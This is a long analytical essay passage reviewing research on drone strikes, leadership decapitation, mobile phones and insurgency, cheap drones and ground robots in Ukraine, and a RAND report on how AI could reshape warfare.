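A pilot with a guided bomb still has to know which man in a village is the insurgent. In 2001 the United States began putting missiles on the Predator, a slow, uncrewed aircraft that could circle for most of a day. Its operators could watch a house, follow the people who left it and fire as soon as they were sure of a target. If such surveillance solves the problem of identifying insurgents, they should do much worse wherever drones can fly freely.

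### Drone strikes in Pakistan

After 2001, al-Qaeda's leaders took refuge in Pakistan's Federally Administered Tribal Areas, seven mountainous districts of about three million people on the Afghan border. The Pakistani state had little presence there, and American troops could not openly enter. The CIA launched about 430 drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2018. The strikes targeted al-Qaeda; the Haqqani network, which fought American troops in Afghanistan; and the Pakistani Taliban, an alliance of some 40 militant leaders and their groups that wants to overthrow Pakistan's government.

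Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, compared weeks with and without strikes in each district from January 2007 to September 2011. They argue that the exact week of a strike was partly a matter of chance, because clouds could hide the target, the drone could be needed in another country, or an official who had to approve the strike could be away. Districts averaged 0.88 terrorist attacks a week, and the estimates imply 0.68 in a week with a strike. Militants also attacked fewer tribal elders, whom they often suspected of working with the government. The researchers found no sign that militants had moved to neighbouring areas. They also found no effect beyond the week of the strike, which suggests that strikes interrupted militant groups without removing most of their fighters.

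The threat of drone strikes may weaken insurgents more than the damage the strikes do. Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, compared areas where American drones could fly with areas where they could not, over time. They estimate that the drone programme reduced insurgent attacks by nine to 13 a month, from about 21 a month in the year before, and casualties by 51 to 86 a month, from about 100. The damage from the strikes was too small to explain the whole decline. Militants who feared a strike travelled less, communicated less and trusted one another less. Osama bin Laden advised his men to leave for the Afghan province of Kunar, where trees and mountains could hide hundreds of them from aircraft.

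Drones could apparently suppress a group without finding most of its members, but only while the group expected drones overhead. *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (Mir, 2018) attributes part of this success to local partners and to acting quickly on information.

Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the wind*, reached the opposite conclusion. They attribute up to 19 per cent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan from 2006 to 2016, and more than 3,000 deaths, to 420 drone strikes. They used daily wind conditions to isolate the effect of the strikes, because strong wind makes drones harder to fly and should not otherwise affect how many attacks terrorists carry out in the following days. Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, reproduced all the results, which makes a calculation error unlikely but does not test the assumption about wind.

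The size of the effect is hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. Mahmood and Jetter estimated in their earlier working paper, *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (2019), that one strike causes more than four extra attacks a day for a week. For 420 strikes, that would be nearly 12,000 attacks, about as many as all of Pakistan suffered in those years.

### Air strikes in Afghanistan

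In *Bombing to Lose?* (2014), Jason Lyall studied a much larger air campaign. He used US Air Force records of nearly 23,000 air strikes and "shows of force", which are low flights without bombing, in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2011. He matched bombed places with similar places that had not been bombed. Insurgents carried out more attacks near the bombed places for at least 90 days afterward. Whether a strike had killed civilians made little difference, so Lyall doubts that revenge was the main cause. He thinks the insurgents wanted to show local people that bombing had not weakened them.

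| Study | What it compares | Attacks it counts | Effect of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Weeks with and without a drone strike | On civilians in the tribal areas, in the same week | Fewer attacks |
| Mir and Moore | Areas open and closed to drones | By insurgents in the area open to drones, by month | Fewer attacks |
| Mahmood and Jetter | Strikes made more or less likely by wind | Anywhere in Pakistan, over days and weeks | More attacks |
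| Lyall | Bombed places and similar unbombed ones | On foreign troops in Afghanistan, over 90 days | More attacks |

Most of these results can be true together. In *The drawbacks of drones*, Erik Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh find that strikes encouraged Pakistani militants to move their operations to cities, which would reduce attacks in the tribal areas and increase them elsewhere. Johnston and Sarbahi looked for displaced attacks only within 150 kilometres, so they would not have detected a shift to Karachi, Pakistan's largest city, which is several times as far away.

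Afghanistan also had many foreign soldiers whom insurgents could attack in retaliation, while American forces had no open presence in the tribal areas. The kind of aircraft may matter too. Johnston and Sarbahi point out that when Lyall looked at drone strikes alone, he found no statistically significant effect in five of his six tests.

The reaction to civilian deaths also differs between wars. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra and colleagues (2010) found that when foreign forces killed civilians in an Afghan district, violence there was higher over the next six months. They found no similar pattern in Iraq, though a later study by Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro, using more detailed data, found a short-term increase there.

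### Do drone strikes create recruits?

None of these studies measured recruitment, so an increase in attacks could come from existing members. For *Drone Blowback*, Shah (2018) asked about recruitment directly in interviews with 167 adults from North Waziristan, the district with the most strikes. Most knew or had heard of someone from their clan or village who had worked with militants, but none believed that the person had done so because a drone strike had killed a relative. Shah also used a police survey of 500 detained terrorists in Sindh, a southern province. When asked what had finally made them join, 41 per cent gave economic reasons, 40 per cent religious ones and 16 per cent psychological ones.

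Butt (2019), in *Article Review 108*, objects that Shah interviewed a convenience sample of people who had fled the area. Four polls in the tribal areas between 2010 and 2017 found that 59 to 76 per cent of residents opposed the strikes. Butt also thinks Shah defines the harm too narrowly. The Taliban responded to strikes by hunting for spies and killed hundreds of elders and their relatives, which is a harm of the programme even if nobody joined the Taliban as a result. This may be compatible with the finding that militants attacked fewer elders in the weeks of strikes, because each strike can keep the Taliban indoors for days even if the campaign makes them more suspicious for years.

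Shah's evidence is fairly good against the idea that bereaved families were a main source of recruits. They may have supplied few recruits partly because there were relatively few such families. According to Butt, the main independent counts imply about one civilian death per strike. Shah's evidence is weaker against the idea that general anger at the United States drove recruitment. In the same police survey, 41 per cent of detainees said that what they saw as Western opposition to Islam had first persuaded them that violence was justified, and drone strikes could easily have contributed to that view.

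### Killing leaders

Many strikes targeted individual commanders in the hope that their groups would collapse. Jenna Jordan, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, examined 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which a group lost a leader to death or arrest. About one in six groups collapsed afterwards, and large, old and religious groups were the most likely to survive. Johnston and Sarbahi object that Jordan selected only groups that had lost a leader, so her data cannot show whether groups that kept their leaders lasted longer.

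Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) examined 207 terrorist groups between 1970 and 2008, comparing those that lost a leader with those that did not. Groups that lost a leader ended sooner, and this held for groups of different sizes and ideologies, according to *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, the Belfer Center's summary of his findings. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end. The effect was half as large by the time a group was ten years old and had probably disappeared by about twenty. Al-Qaeda was 23 years old when American forces killed bin Laden in 2011, so by this estimate his death came too late to make much difference to its survival.

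Governments may be better at catching the leaders of groups that are already failing, which could make removing leaders look more effective than it is. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) therefore compared successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with failed ones. After successful attempts, governments were roughly 30 percentage points more likely to win, and insurgents attacked less often.

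Rigterink's *The Wane of Command* (2020) applied a similar method to drone strikes in Pakistan and found an increase in violence. According to Political Science Now's *Drone strikes targeting terrorist leaders could increase terrorism*, 137 of the roughly 379 strikes she examined targeted an individual leader. Whether the leader was killed seems to have depended mostly on luck. In three of the six months after a leader's death, his group carried out 48 to 70 per cent more attacks worldwide than it would have if he had survived the strike. The difference was not statistically significant in the other three months.

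Rigterink thinks the new leaders could not control their men. Experienced leaders often restrain attacks that would turn the public against them, but a successor has less authority and has to hide from the same drones. Her more detailed results support this. Attacks on civilians and attacks that no group claimed increased, and groups fought more among themselves.

A group can therefore become more violent while it is falling apart. Price measured whether groups ended, and Rigterink measured how often they attacked in the next six months, so their findings are compatible. Peru's Shining Path shrank quickly after police caught its founder, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992, partly by searching the rubbish from his hiding place. An American air strike killed the founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2006, but the group, by then called Islamic State, captured Mosul eight years later. American drones had killed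 38 senior members of al-Qaeda in Pakistan by August 2014. Al-Qaeda has not managed another attack on the scale of 2001, but its branches in Somalia and the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, have grown into large insurgencies.

### Mobile phones

Phones helped Americans find militants, but they also help militants organise. Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann studied both effects in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015), using the dates on which a large Iraqi company switched on its towers between 2004 and 2009. Insurgent violence fell in places that gained coverage. Civilians there could report insurgents without being seen near a soldier, and American forces could intercept the insurgents' calls.

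In *Technology and Collective Action* (2013), Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found the opposite in Africa. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres wide and compared phone coverage in 2007 with violence in 2008. Organised violence was more likely in squares with coverage, after they accounted for differences such as population and wealth. They argue that phones help rebels recruit and coordinate.

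Reporting bias may explain some of the African result. Using records from Afghanistan, Weidmann later showed that journalists are more likely to report an attack in an area with phone coverage, which makes such areas look more violent than others. But phones may also have had different effects in Iraq and Africa. The American military in Iraq had the equipment to intercept calls and troops who could act on a tip within hours, while many African governments had neither. The Taliban evidently thought that phones helped their enemies. In 2008 they ordered Afghan phone companies to switch off their towers at night, and attacked the towers of those that refused.

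Civilians also use phones to warn one another. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* describes a study in which calls within 15 miles of a drone strike doubled in the first hour. News of a strike, accurate or not, can therefore reach far more people than saw it.

### Dynamite, the Kalashnikov and airliners

Rebels and terrorists also gain from technology directly. In *Power to the People* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes closed technologies, which governments control, from open ones, which anyone can buy and modify. Stealth aircraft are closed and dynamite was open. She argues that violent groups usually choose technology that is cheap, simple, easy to carry and effective enough, rather than the most advanced weapons, and that they often use it in ways its inventor did not expect.

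Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction, and revolutionaries could soon buy or steal it. In February 1880 a Russian group set off a large charge under the Winter Palace dining room, killing 11 people but not Tsar Alexander II. The group killed him with home-made bombs the following year, but his son became tsar and gave the police more power. Over the next decades anarchists used dynamite in Europe and America to frighten the public but overthrew no government.

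The Kalashnikov rifle, which the Soviet army adopted in 1949, did more to change who could win. It works when dirty, needs little training and gives a rebel almost the same firepower as a government infantryman. The Soviet Union gave it away and let its allies build their own, and as many as 100 million may exist. Unlike a bomb, a rifle helps a group hold a village as well as frighten people. But its effect on the rebels' success is hard to separate from the effects of Soviet aid and nationalism.

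On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda attacked the United States with airliners, which it could neither build nor buy. Nineteen men with small knives hijacked four of them and flew three into buildings. The official American inquiry estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. The method lost much of its effect within hours, because it relied on passengers expecting an ordinary hijacking. Passengers on the fourth aircraft learned by phone what had happened to the others and fought back, and the hijackers crashed it in a field. Airlines then reinforced their cockpit doors. Bin Laden had hoped the attack would drive American forces out of the Muslim world, but it led to the invasion of Afghanistan.

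### Rebels with drones

Islamic State was the first group to use commercial drones as weapons on a large scale. It had flown hobby quadcopters for scouting and propaganda since 2014. In October 2016 a booby-trapped drone killed two Kurdish fighters who were examining it near Mosul. By early 2017 the group was dropping grenades from quadcopters on Iraqi troops in the city. General Raymond Thomas, who led American special operations forces, recalled a day when about 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance almost stopped. American aircraft controlled the sky but could do little against drones that small and low. Jammers and raids on workshops reduced the threat, and Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July 2017 after nine months of street fighting.

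Since then drones have spread to many other groups. Syrian rebels used armed drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in late 2024, mostly to support infantry advancing in the open. Guerrillas in Colombia brought down a police helicopter in a drone attack in August 2025, killing 13 officers. Helicopters had been one of the state's main advantages because they could move its forces over guerrilla-held jungle and mountains.

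Hamas used drones to attack Israel's surveillance system around Gaza. Israel had surrounded Gaza with a fence equipped with cameras, sensors and remotely controlled machine guns, and expected to need relatively few soldiers to guard it. On 7 October 2023 Hamas dropped explosives from commercial drones on the towers that connected this equipment. Thousands of attackers then crossed the border, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

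### The Houthis

The Houthis, who rule most of Yemen's population, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023. From 15 March to 6 May 2025 the United States bombed them to stop the attacks. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets and spent over $1 billion, and the Houthis shot down about seven Reaper drones, which cost around $30 million each. One American strike hit a detention centre for African migrants and killed at least 68 people.

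President Trump said the Houthis had "capitulated". In a deal Oman arranged, they agreed not to attack American ships, but they kept firing at Israel and in July sank two cargo ships. The bombing therefore won only a narrow concession. It did not threaten Houthi rule, because no army was ready to take advantage of it. Israel killed the Houthi prime minister and several other ministers in August, and the movement appointed a replacement within days.

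### Hezbollah

Israel did much better against Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed movement in Lebanon. Hezbollah had told its members to give up smartphones because Israel could track them, and issued them pagers instead. Israeli intelligence had secretly sold Hezbollah pagers with explosives inside. On 17 September 2024 Israel detonated thousands of them, and it did the same with walkie-talkies the next day. The two attacks killed about 40 people, including at least two children, and wounded some 3,000.

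This was an unusual solution to the identification problem. Hezbollah had given the devices to its own people, so Israel did not need to find those people one by one. The method depended on years of preparation and would be hard to repeat. Within two weeks Israeli aircraft had also killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and many of its senior commanders. Israeli ground troops then entered southern Lebanon.

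In November Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire, although it had promised to fight until the war in Gaza ended. Precise attacks, supported by a limited invasion, had forced it to give up a major aim. A month later it lost its supply route through Syria when Assad fell. But Hezbollah survived. It refused to cooperate when Lebanon's government told its army in August 2025 to prepare a plan for disarming the group, and Israel was still bombing its men and depots at the end of that year. After Israel killed an earlier Hezbollah leader in 1992, his successor, Nasrallah, made the movement far stronger.

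### Hamas

Gaza is small, flat and enclosed, and Israel has watched it closely for decades, so surveillance should work better there than almost anywhere. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Gazans as suspected militants, and that officers accepted an error rate of about 10 per cent. The Israeli army said it used only a database for cross-checking intelligence. Even correct identification did not protect civilians, because the army often bombed suspects at home with their families, according to +972. By the ceasefire of October 2025 the war had killed more than 67,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians.

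Israel killed most of the leaders who had planned the attack of 7 October. It searched for the most important of them, Yahya Sinwar, for a year with drones, informers and intercepted calls, but an ordinary infantry patrol found him by chance in Rafah in October 2024.

Hamas could no longer launch an attack like its original one, but it could still recruit fighters. In January 2025 Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the United States believed that Hamas had recruited almost as many new militants as it had lost. When Israeli troops withdrew from part of Gaza that October, no other Palestinian force was there to replace Hamas. Its armed members returned to the streets, fought rival clans and executed people they accused of collaborating.

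### Terrorism in 2025

Terrorism has declined worldwide. The Institute for Economics and Peace, in *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026), counted 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025, 28 per cent fewer than in 2024, and 2,944 attacks, 22 per cent fewer. Both figures were the lowest since 2007. In Western countries, however, deaths rose from about 15 to 57. The institute's count is much narrower than UCDP's count of deliberate attacks on civilians, which includes massacres by armies and paramilitary forces.

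The decline does not necessarily mean that terrorist groups are weaker. Almost a third of it occurred in Burkina Faso, where deaths fell from 1,532 to 846, according to Vision of Humanity's *Countries most impacted by terrorism in 2026*. Jihadists control much of the countryside there. If Kalyvas is right that armed groups kill fewer civilians where their control is secure, the drop in deaths could partly reflect the jihadists' success.

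By contrast, terrorism increased in Pakistan, which ranked first in the institute's index for the first time. In its worst year since 2013, it had 1,139 deaths and 1,045 attacks. Vision of Humanity links the increase to militants along the Afghan border. The American drone campaign there ended in 2018, and the Afghan Taliban returned to power in 2021. The deadliest of these militant groups is the Pakistani Taliban, whose first two leaders died in American drone strikes in 2009 and 2013.

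## Are drones and AI replacing soldiers on the battlefield?

The war in Ukraine is a better test of whether new weapons replace soldiers than the one-sided Gulf War. Two large armies launch thousands of drones at each other every day, and both have had almost five years to learn how to use and survive them. These drones are much cheaper than the American ones that hunted militants in Pakistan, which cost millions of dollars each and which the militants had little chance of shooting down.

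### How cheap drones made movement deadly

Ukraine began the war with a few hundred drones and now makes millions of them a year, as the military historian Eliot Cohen notes in *War and the Modern Battlefield*, edited by Jones and Daniels (2025). Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small drones that carry a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot watches the camera's picture through goggles and flies the drone into its target.

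These drones are cheap because they use the same kinds of parts as phones. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that a satellite-navigation receiver costs 0.13 per cent of what it did in 1980. The price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, would pay for more than 130 FPV drones. Even if only one in ten succeeds, that is 13 successful attacks. A Javelin gunner also has to fire from the open and gives away his position, while a drone pilot can sit in a cellar several kilometres away. Davis estimates that one pilot can send six drones at an approaching tank before it is close enough to shoot back.

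Other drones circle overhead and look for targets. When one spots a truck or a group of soldiers, its operator passes on the position, and an attack drone can arrive within minutes. Soldiers call the area where this happens the kill zone. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry planned in early 2026 for a zone 15 to 20 kilometres deep. By November it was up to 30 kilometres deep, according to *Russia’s Army Bleeds Faster Than Ever and Still Walks Backwards* (Boserup, 2026).

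Longer-range drones attack the roads behind the zone. In 2025 Russian trucks could drive to within about 30 kilometres of the front with little fear of attack. Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones have since disrupted those routes and left front-line troops short of ammunition.

The zone is deadly only while drones can see into it. In the winter of 2025–26, thick fog helped Russia move substantial armoured forces into the city of Pokrovsk, which it has since captured. Axe (2026) reports in *The Russians Attacked Under Fog* that by the following November Ukraine had drones that could see through fog.

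### Infantry, tanks and artillery

*The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (Maurin, 2026) describes two positions that Ukrainian troops tried to hold near Pokrovsk in January 2025, when Maurin was fighting there as a volunteer. One was an open trench 80 metres long, with bunkers and firing slits. The first eight men from his platoon to enter it were out of action in less than a day, and the next four in less than ten minutes. A few hundred metres away, six men in two camouflaged holes among the trees held out against the same assault for ten days. The Russians knew in advance where the trench was, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but it shows why infantry now live in cellars, tunnels and small dugouts.

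Soldiers have also spread out much further than in earlier wars. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in some sectors at most 12 Ukrainians hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front, or about one soldier for every 400 to 800 metres. Drones make such a thin line possible, but Ukraine resorted to it because it is short of soldiers. Livingstone reports that front-line units are often at only 50 to 60 per cent of their intended strength, and that about 200,000 troops are absent without leave. The thin line is therefore weak evidence that Ukraine needs fewer infantry.

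Tanks now mostly stay hidden and fire from a distance, because vehicles that approach the front rarely last long. Estimates of how many vehicles drones destroy vary widely. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British research institute, estimated in February 2025 that drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Davis cites a report that FPV drones caused half of the losses of the T-90, one of Russia's best tanks. But Mandle (2026), in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, cites reports that FPV drones destroy only 10 to 15 per cent of vehicles, and that most of their attacks hit vehicles that mines or missiles have already stopped. The estimates differ partly because they cover different drones and periods, and partly because a tank that hits a mine and then burns after a drone attack can count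 as a loss to either.

Estimates of human casualties have similar problems. Artillery killed and wounded more soldiers than any other weapon in 2022. In March 2025, Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the New York Times that drones were causing about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides. Drones film their own attacks, so armies probably record drone casualties more completely than artillery casualties, but the change since 2022 is too large for recording alone to explain.

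Drones have taken over much of the killing near the front, but artillery remains important. Ukraine still fires millions of shells a year, and shells work in fog and cannot be jammed. Mandle argues that conventional munitions still account for most of Ukraine's long-range and precision fire.

### Remote control and autonomy

A person steers nearly all of these drones, though people often call them robots or AI weapons. Most pilots control FPV drones by radio, and the enemy can jam the connection by transmitting a stronger signal on the same frequency. Jamming can also block satellite navigation. Both armies have responded with drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, since nobody can jam a signal inside a cable.

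Another solution is terminal guidance software, which keeps a drone flying towards the target its pilot selected if the connection fails. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that one Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300 per drone, and cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. About five times as many of a pilot's drones would then reach their targets, but the pilot still has to find and choose each target.

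According to Steckler, every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Some companies are developing swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another. But in January 2026 the head of the firm that makes the $300 module called reports about swarms "overstated".

Fully autonomous drones would need to tell a working tank from a wreck, a soldier from a civilian and a real gun from a plywood copy. The best object-detection software that fits on a small device performs roughly 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions. Power is also a limit, and Davis points out that a drone could carry a powerful data-centre chip, but its battery would run the chip for only about ten seconds. Larger aircraft have fewer of these problems, so they may become autonomous sooner than the cheap drones that do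 most of the fighting.

It is easier for a robot to drive itself than to decide whom to attack. In November 2026, Ukrainian soldiers reported that a ground robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres on a mission without an operator, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). The soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand.

### The robots that held and took positions

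Ground robots are small vehicles on wheels or tracks. Ukraine first used them mostly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, because drones had made it too dangerous to drive trucks near the front. Two stories about robots in combat have attracted the most attention.

In late 2025 Ukraine's Third Army Corps announced that one robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, adds that an operator controlled it remotely and that it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, so someone had to service it about twenty times. The only source for the claim is the corps that ran the mission, but it is plausible, because a remote-controlled machine gun can stop people from crossing open ground without anyone behind it.

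On 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had taken an enemy position without infantry for the first time in the war. Newsit's *Ζελένσκι* (2026) notes that he did not say where, and he seems to have been describing an event from the previous year. Mykola Zinkevych, whose unit carried out such an operation, told Kottasová and colleagues that it happened in summer 2025 and that the Russians surrendered without a shot. A Finnish article from July 2025, Verkkouutiset's *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää*, also mentions Russians surrendering to drones and ground robots. Notizie.it's *Sistemi senza pilota in prima linea* (2026) cites the analyst Ivan Stupak, who suggested that the position may have been minor.

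A larger attempt may have failed. Russian channels published footage of what they described as an attack by 28 Ukrainian robots near the town of Lyman in late October 2026. Most supposedly carried anti-tank weapons or grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate among the defenders. The channels claimed Russian drones destroyed them. Ukraine had not confirmed the attack by early November, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026). If the story is true, attacking robots are vulnerable to drones, just as attacking tanks are.

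Deliveries are much better evidence of change than these assaults. Zelensky said in April that robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months, and that each had saved a life. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 31,398 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January. The vast majority were supply runs, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most soldiers who carry supplies survive the trip, so the number of lives saved must be far lower than the number of missions. But robots now make about a thousand dangerous trips a day that people used to make. At Pokrovsk in November 2025, they brought up to 90 per cent of supplies to the front line.

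### Why Ukraine still needs infantry

Zinkevych aimed to replace a third of the infantry with drones and robots in 2026. By July, Ukrainian defence officials were describing this as a future possibility, according to Srugim's *צבא של רובוטים* (2026). They also estimated that robots could take over most front-line deliveries if Ukraine bought 150,000 to 200,000 a year. Zelensky's target was 50,000 robots by the end of 2026.

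Robert Tollast, a land warfare specialist at RUSI, expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory, much as tanks do without infantry. Kirichenko writes that Russia sends small groups on foot to slip between Ukrainian positions and hide in buildings, so Ukraine still needs soldiers to search the rooms and cellars and then stay there. A robot can shoot at a doorway, but it cannot easily climb stairs, move rubble or repair its own track.

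Oleksandr Yabchanka, a Ukrainian captain, said in 2025 that robots had so far reduced the risk to soldiers but not the number of soldiers, since each robot needs a crew. Many of the people who once carried ammunition through the kill zone can now steer a robot from a shelter behind it, which makes them much more likely to survive.

Ukraine and Russia both still seem to need infantry, despite having millions of drones. Ukraine makes more drones than almost any other country, yet Boserup identifies a lack of infantry as its main weakness. Russia was sending even more infantry towards the town of Dobropillia in November. Few armies have stronger reasons than Ukraine's to save lives by replacing soldiers with drones, so its reliance on infantry is probably not just habit, although armies were slow to give up cavalry.

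Drones have so far partly displaced infantry from two jobs, carrying supplies and watching open ground. To displace infantry from clearing and holding places as well, they would need to move through buildings and operate without radio contact. Ukraine has tested early versions of both abilities but has not used either on a large scale.

### Revolution or adaptation?

Biddle argues that adaptation in Ukraine has been gradual, partly by comparing the war with the two world wars. Russia lost more than half of its tanks in the first year. But Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had at the start of that year, and nobody concluded that tanks were obsolete. In his view, attacks in Ukraine succeeded or failed for the same reasons as in 1918, such as how deep the defence was and how well the attackers combined their weapons.

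In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and four colleagues reached a similar conclusion about earlier wars. They examined Syria, Libya and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, and found that drones did best where air defences were old or badly run. Defenders with good radar, missiles and jammers shot down many drones. The drones also worked alongside artillery and infantry instead of replacing them. This is good evidence against the claim that Turkey's TB2, a drone that costs several million dollars, had made armies helpless. It applies less well to Ukraine, where most drones cost less than the missiles used to shoot them down.

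Mandle of the US Army War College argues that drones are an evolution because they have not decided the war, they depend on human operators, and countermeasures are improving. He makes an exception for fully autonomous swarms, which he thinks could overwhelm any opponent without swarms of its own.

Events have weakened the first of these reasons. Russia gained about 120 square kilometres of Ukraine in the first ten months of 2026, compared with roughly 4,850 in the whole of 2025. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the front, attributes the difference to Ukraine's mid-range drones. *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) has an optimistic title, because stopping an offensive is not the same as winning and Russia still holds nearly a fifth of the country. In the last week of November, Russia took more ground north of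 Kharkiv while Ukraine gained none, according to *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026).

Cohen disagrees with Mandle and thinks drones have become so numerous that they have changed the nature of the fighting. He cites the war at sea, where drones helped destroy more than 30 per cent of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Although Ukraine had almost no navy, most of the remaining Russian ships left Crimea for ports further east, and Ukrainian grain ships could sail again. Ukrainian missiles also contributed, sinking the fleet's flagship in 2022. Even so, this is the war's clearest case of cheap weapons making a conventional force nearly useless for its main purpose, partly because ships cannot dig in or hide under trees as soldiers can.

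On land, Watling thinks the usual argument about whether drones favour attack or defence misses the problem. An attacker has to gather enough troops to take a place, and then keep them there, while the enemy can see and strike a wide area around it. Davis explains the problem with equations that Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, devised for missile battles between ships. Unlike Lanchester, Hughes assumed that missiles arrive in salvos, some of which the defender stops. In a simplified form, a column of B vehicles loses

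(D − sB)/h

vehicles when D well-aimed drones attack it at once. Each vehicle can stop s drones, and it takes h hits to destroy one. Suppose ten vehicles can each stop two drones, and two hits destroy a vehicle. An attack by 20 drones then destroys nothing, while an attack by 40 destroys the whole column. A defence can therefore seem to work well until the enemy sends somewhat more drones, and drones are cheap enough that the enemy often can.

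Davis concludes that troops must cross the kill zone scattered, gather briefly to take their objective, then scatter again. The US Army's pentomic divisions could not coordinate such scattered units in the 1950s, but Ukrainian troops have better radios, cheap satellite internet and a shared digital map.

Drones cannot yet reliably find hidden, dispersed troops, as the six men in their holes near Pokrovsk showed, so the war has not refuted Biddle's theory. But hiding has become much harder, and Maurin reports that drones now fly into dugouts to look for people. The war supports Biddle's view that armies need to disperse, hide and combine weapons, but it also supports his critics' point that doing so now takes much of an army's effort and leaves little for attacking.

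### Could armies still manoeuvre? Operation Vivaldi

Ukraine's autumn offensive near Lyman, Operation Vivaldi, is the best recent test of whether an army can still attack through the kill zone. Ukrainian drones struck Russian supply lines over the summer of 2026. In September, infantry, armoured vehicles and robots attacked while drone crews hunted Russian drone pilots. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) reports that large bomber drones carried ground robots behind Russian positions, and that radio beacons guided Ukrainian drones when Russia jammed satellite navigation. By mid-October, Ukraine had retaken 277 square kilometres, according to the general in charge.

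Barros believes the operation showed that armoured vehicles can move again if an army first disables the enemy's drones and supplies. Ryan, a retired Australian general, also sees a return of offensive manoeuvre, with robots supporting combined arms instead of replacing them. Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) uses videos published by both sides and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes small groups of infantry wearing down the defence for months and advancing 10 to 15 kilometres, as in other recent operations.

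The two accounts disagree more about how to label the events than about what happened. Vehicles advanced in Vivaldi, but slowly and not far. By Zelensky's count, Ukraine retook more than 6,000 square kilometres in the first twelve days of September 2022, over twenty times as much as in Vivaldi, when it faced few drones and a thinly held Russian line. Vivaldi used one of Ukraine's best corps and had plenty of equipment, so it does not show that an average force could do the same.

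### RAND's four competitions

The war in Ukraine shows what drones can do while people steer them. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) consider what might change if AI did more of the thinking. Their January report from the research institute RAND, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber attack against cyber defence.

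The first contest depends on Lanchester's square law, which calculates a force's strength by multiplying the effectiveness of its weapons by the square of their number. Germany's Me 262, the first jet fighter in service, was about nine times as effective as the American P-51, so three times as many P-51s were enough to match it. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* gives the example of 300 superb aircraft, each nine times as effective as its opponents, against 950 simpler ones. The superb aircraft have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the simpler ones have 950², or 902,500, so the simpler force wins with about 300 aircraft left.

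AI could make it cheaper to field large numbers of aircraft. An aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or training flights, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. The RAND researchers estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs about 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter would, so an air force could buy 4.7 robotic fighters for the price of each J-20. If a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, the J-20 would have to be more than 22 times as effective as the robotic fighter to win.

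That calculation assumes that every aircraft can reach the battle and find a target. Small, cheap aircraft usually have a shorter range, which is a serious limitation over the Pacific, and a stealthy opponent might destroy their bases or tankers without meeting them in the air. The Me 262 is also an imperfect example, because Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots as well. The square law strongly supports using large numbers of cheap weapons when both sides can reach each other easily, as in Ukraine, but the case is weaker elsewhere.

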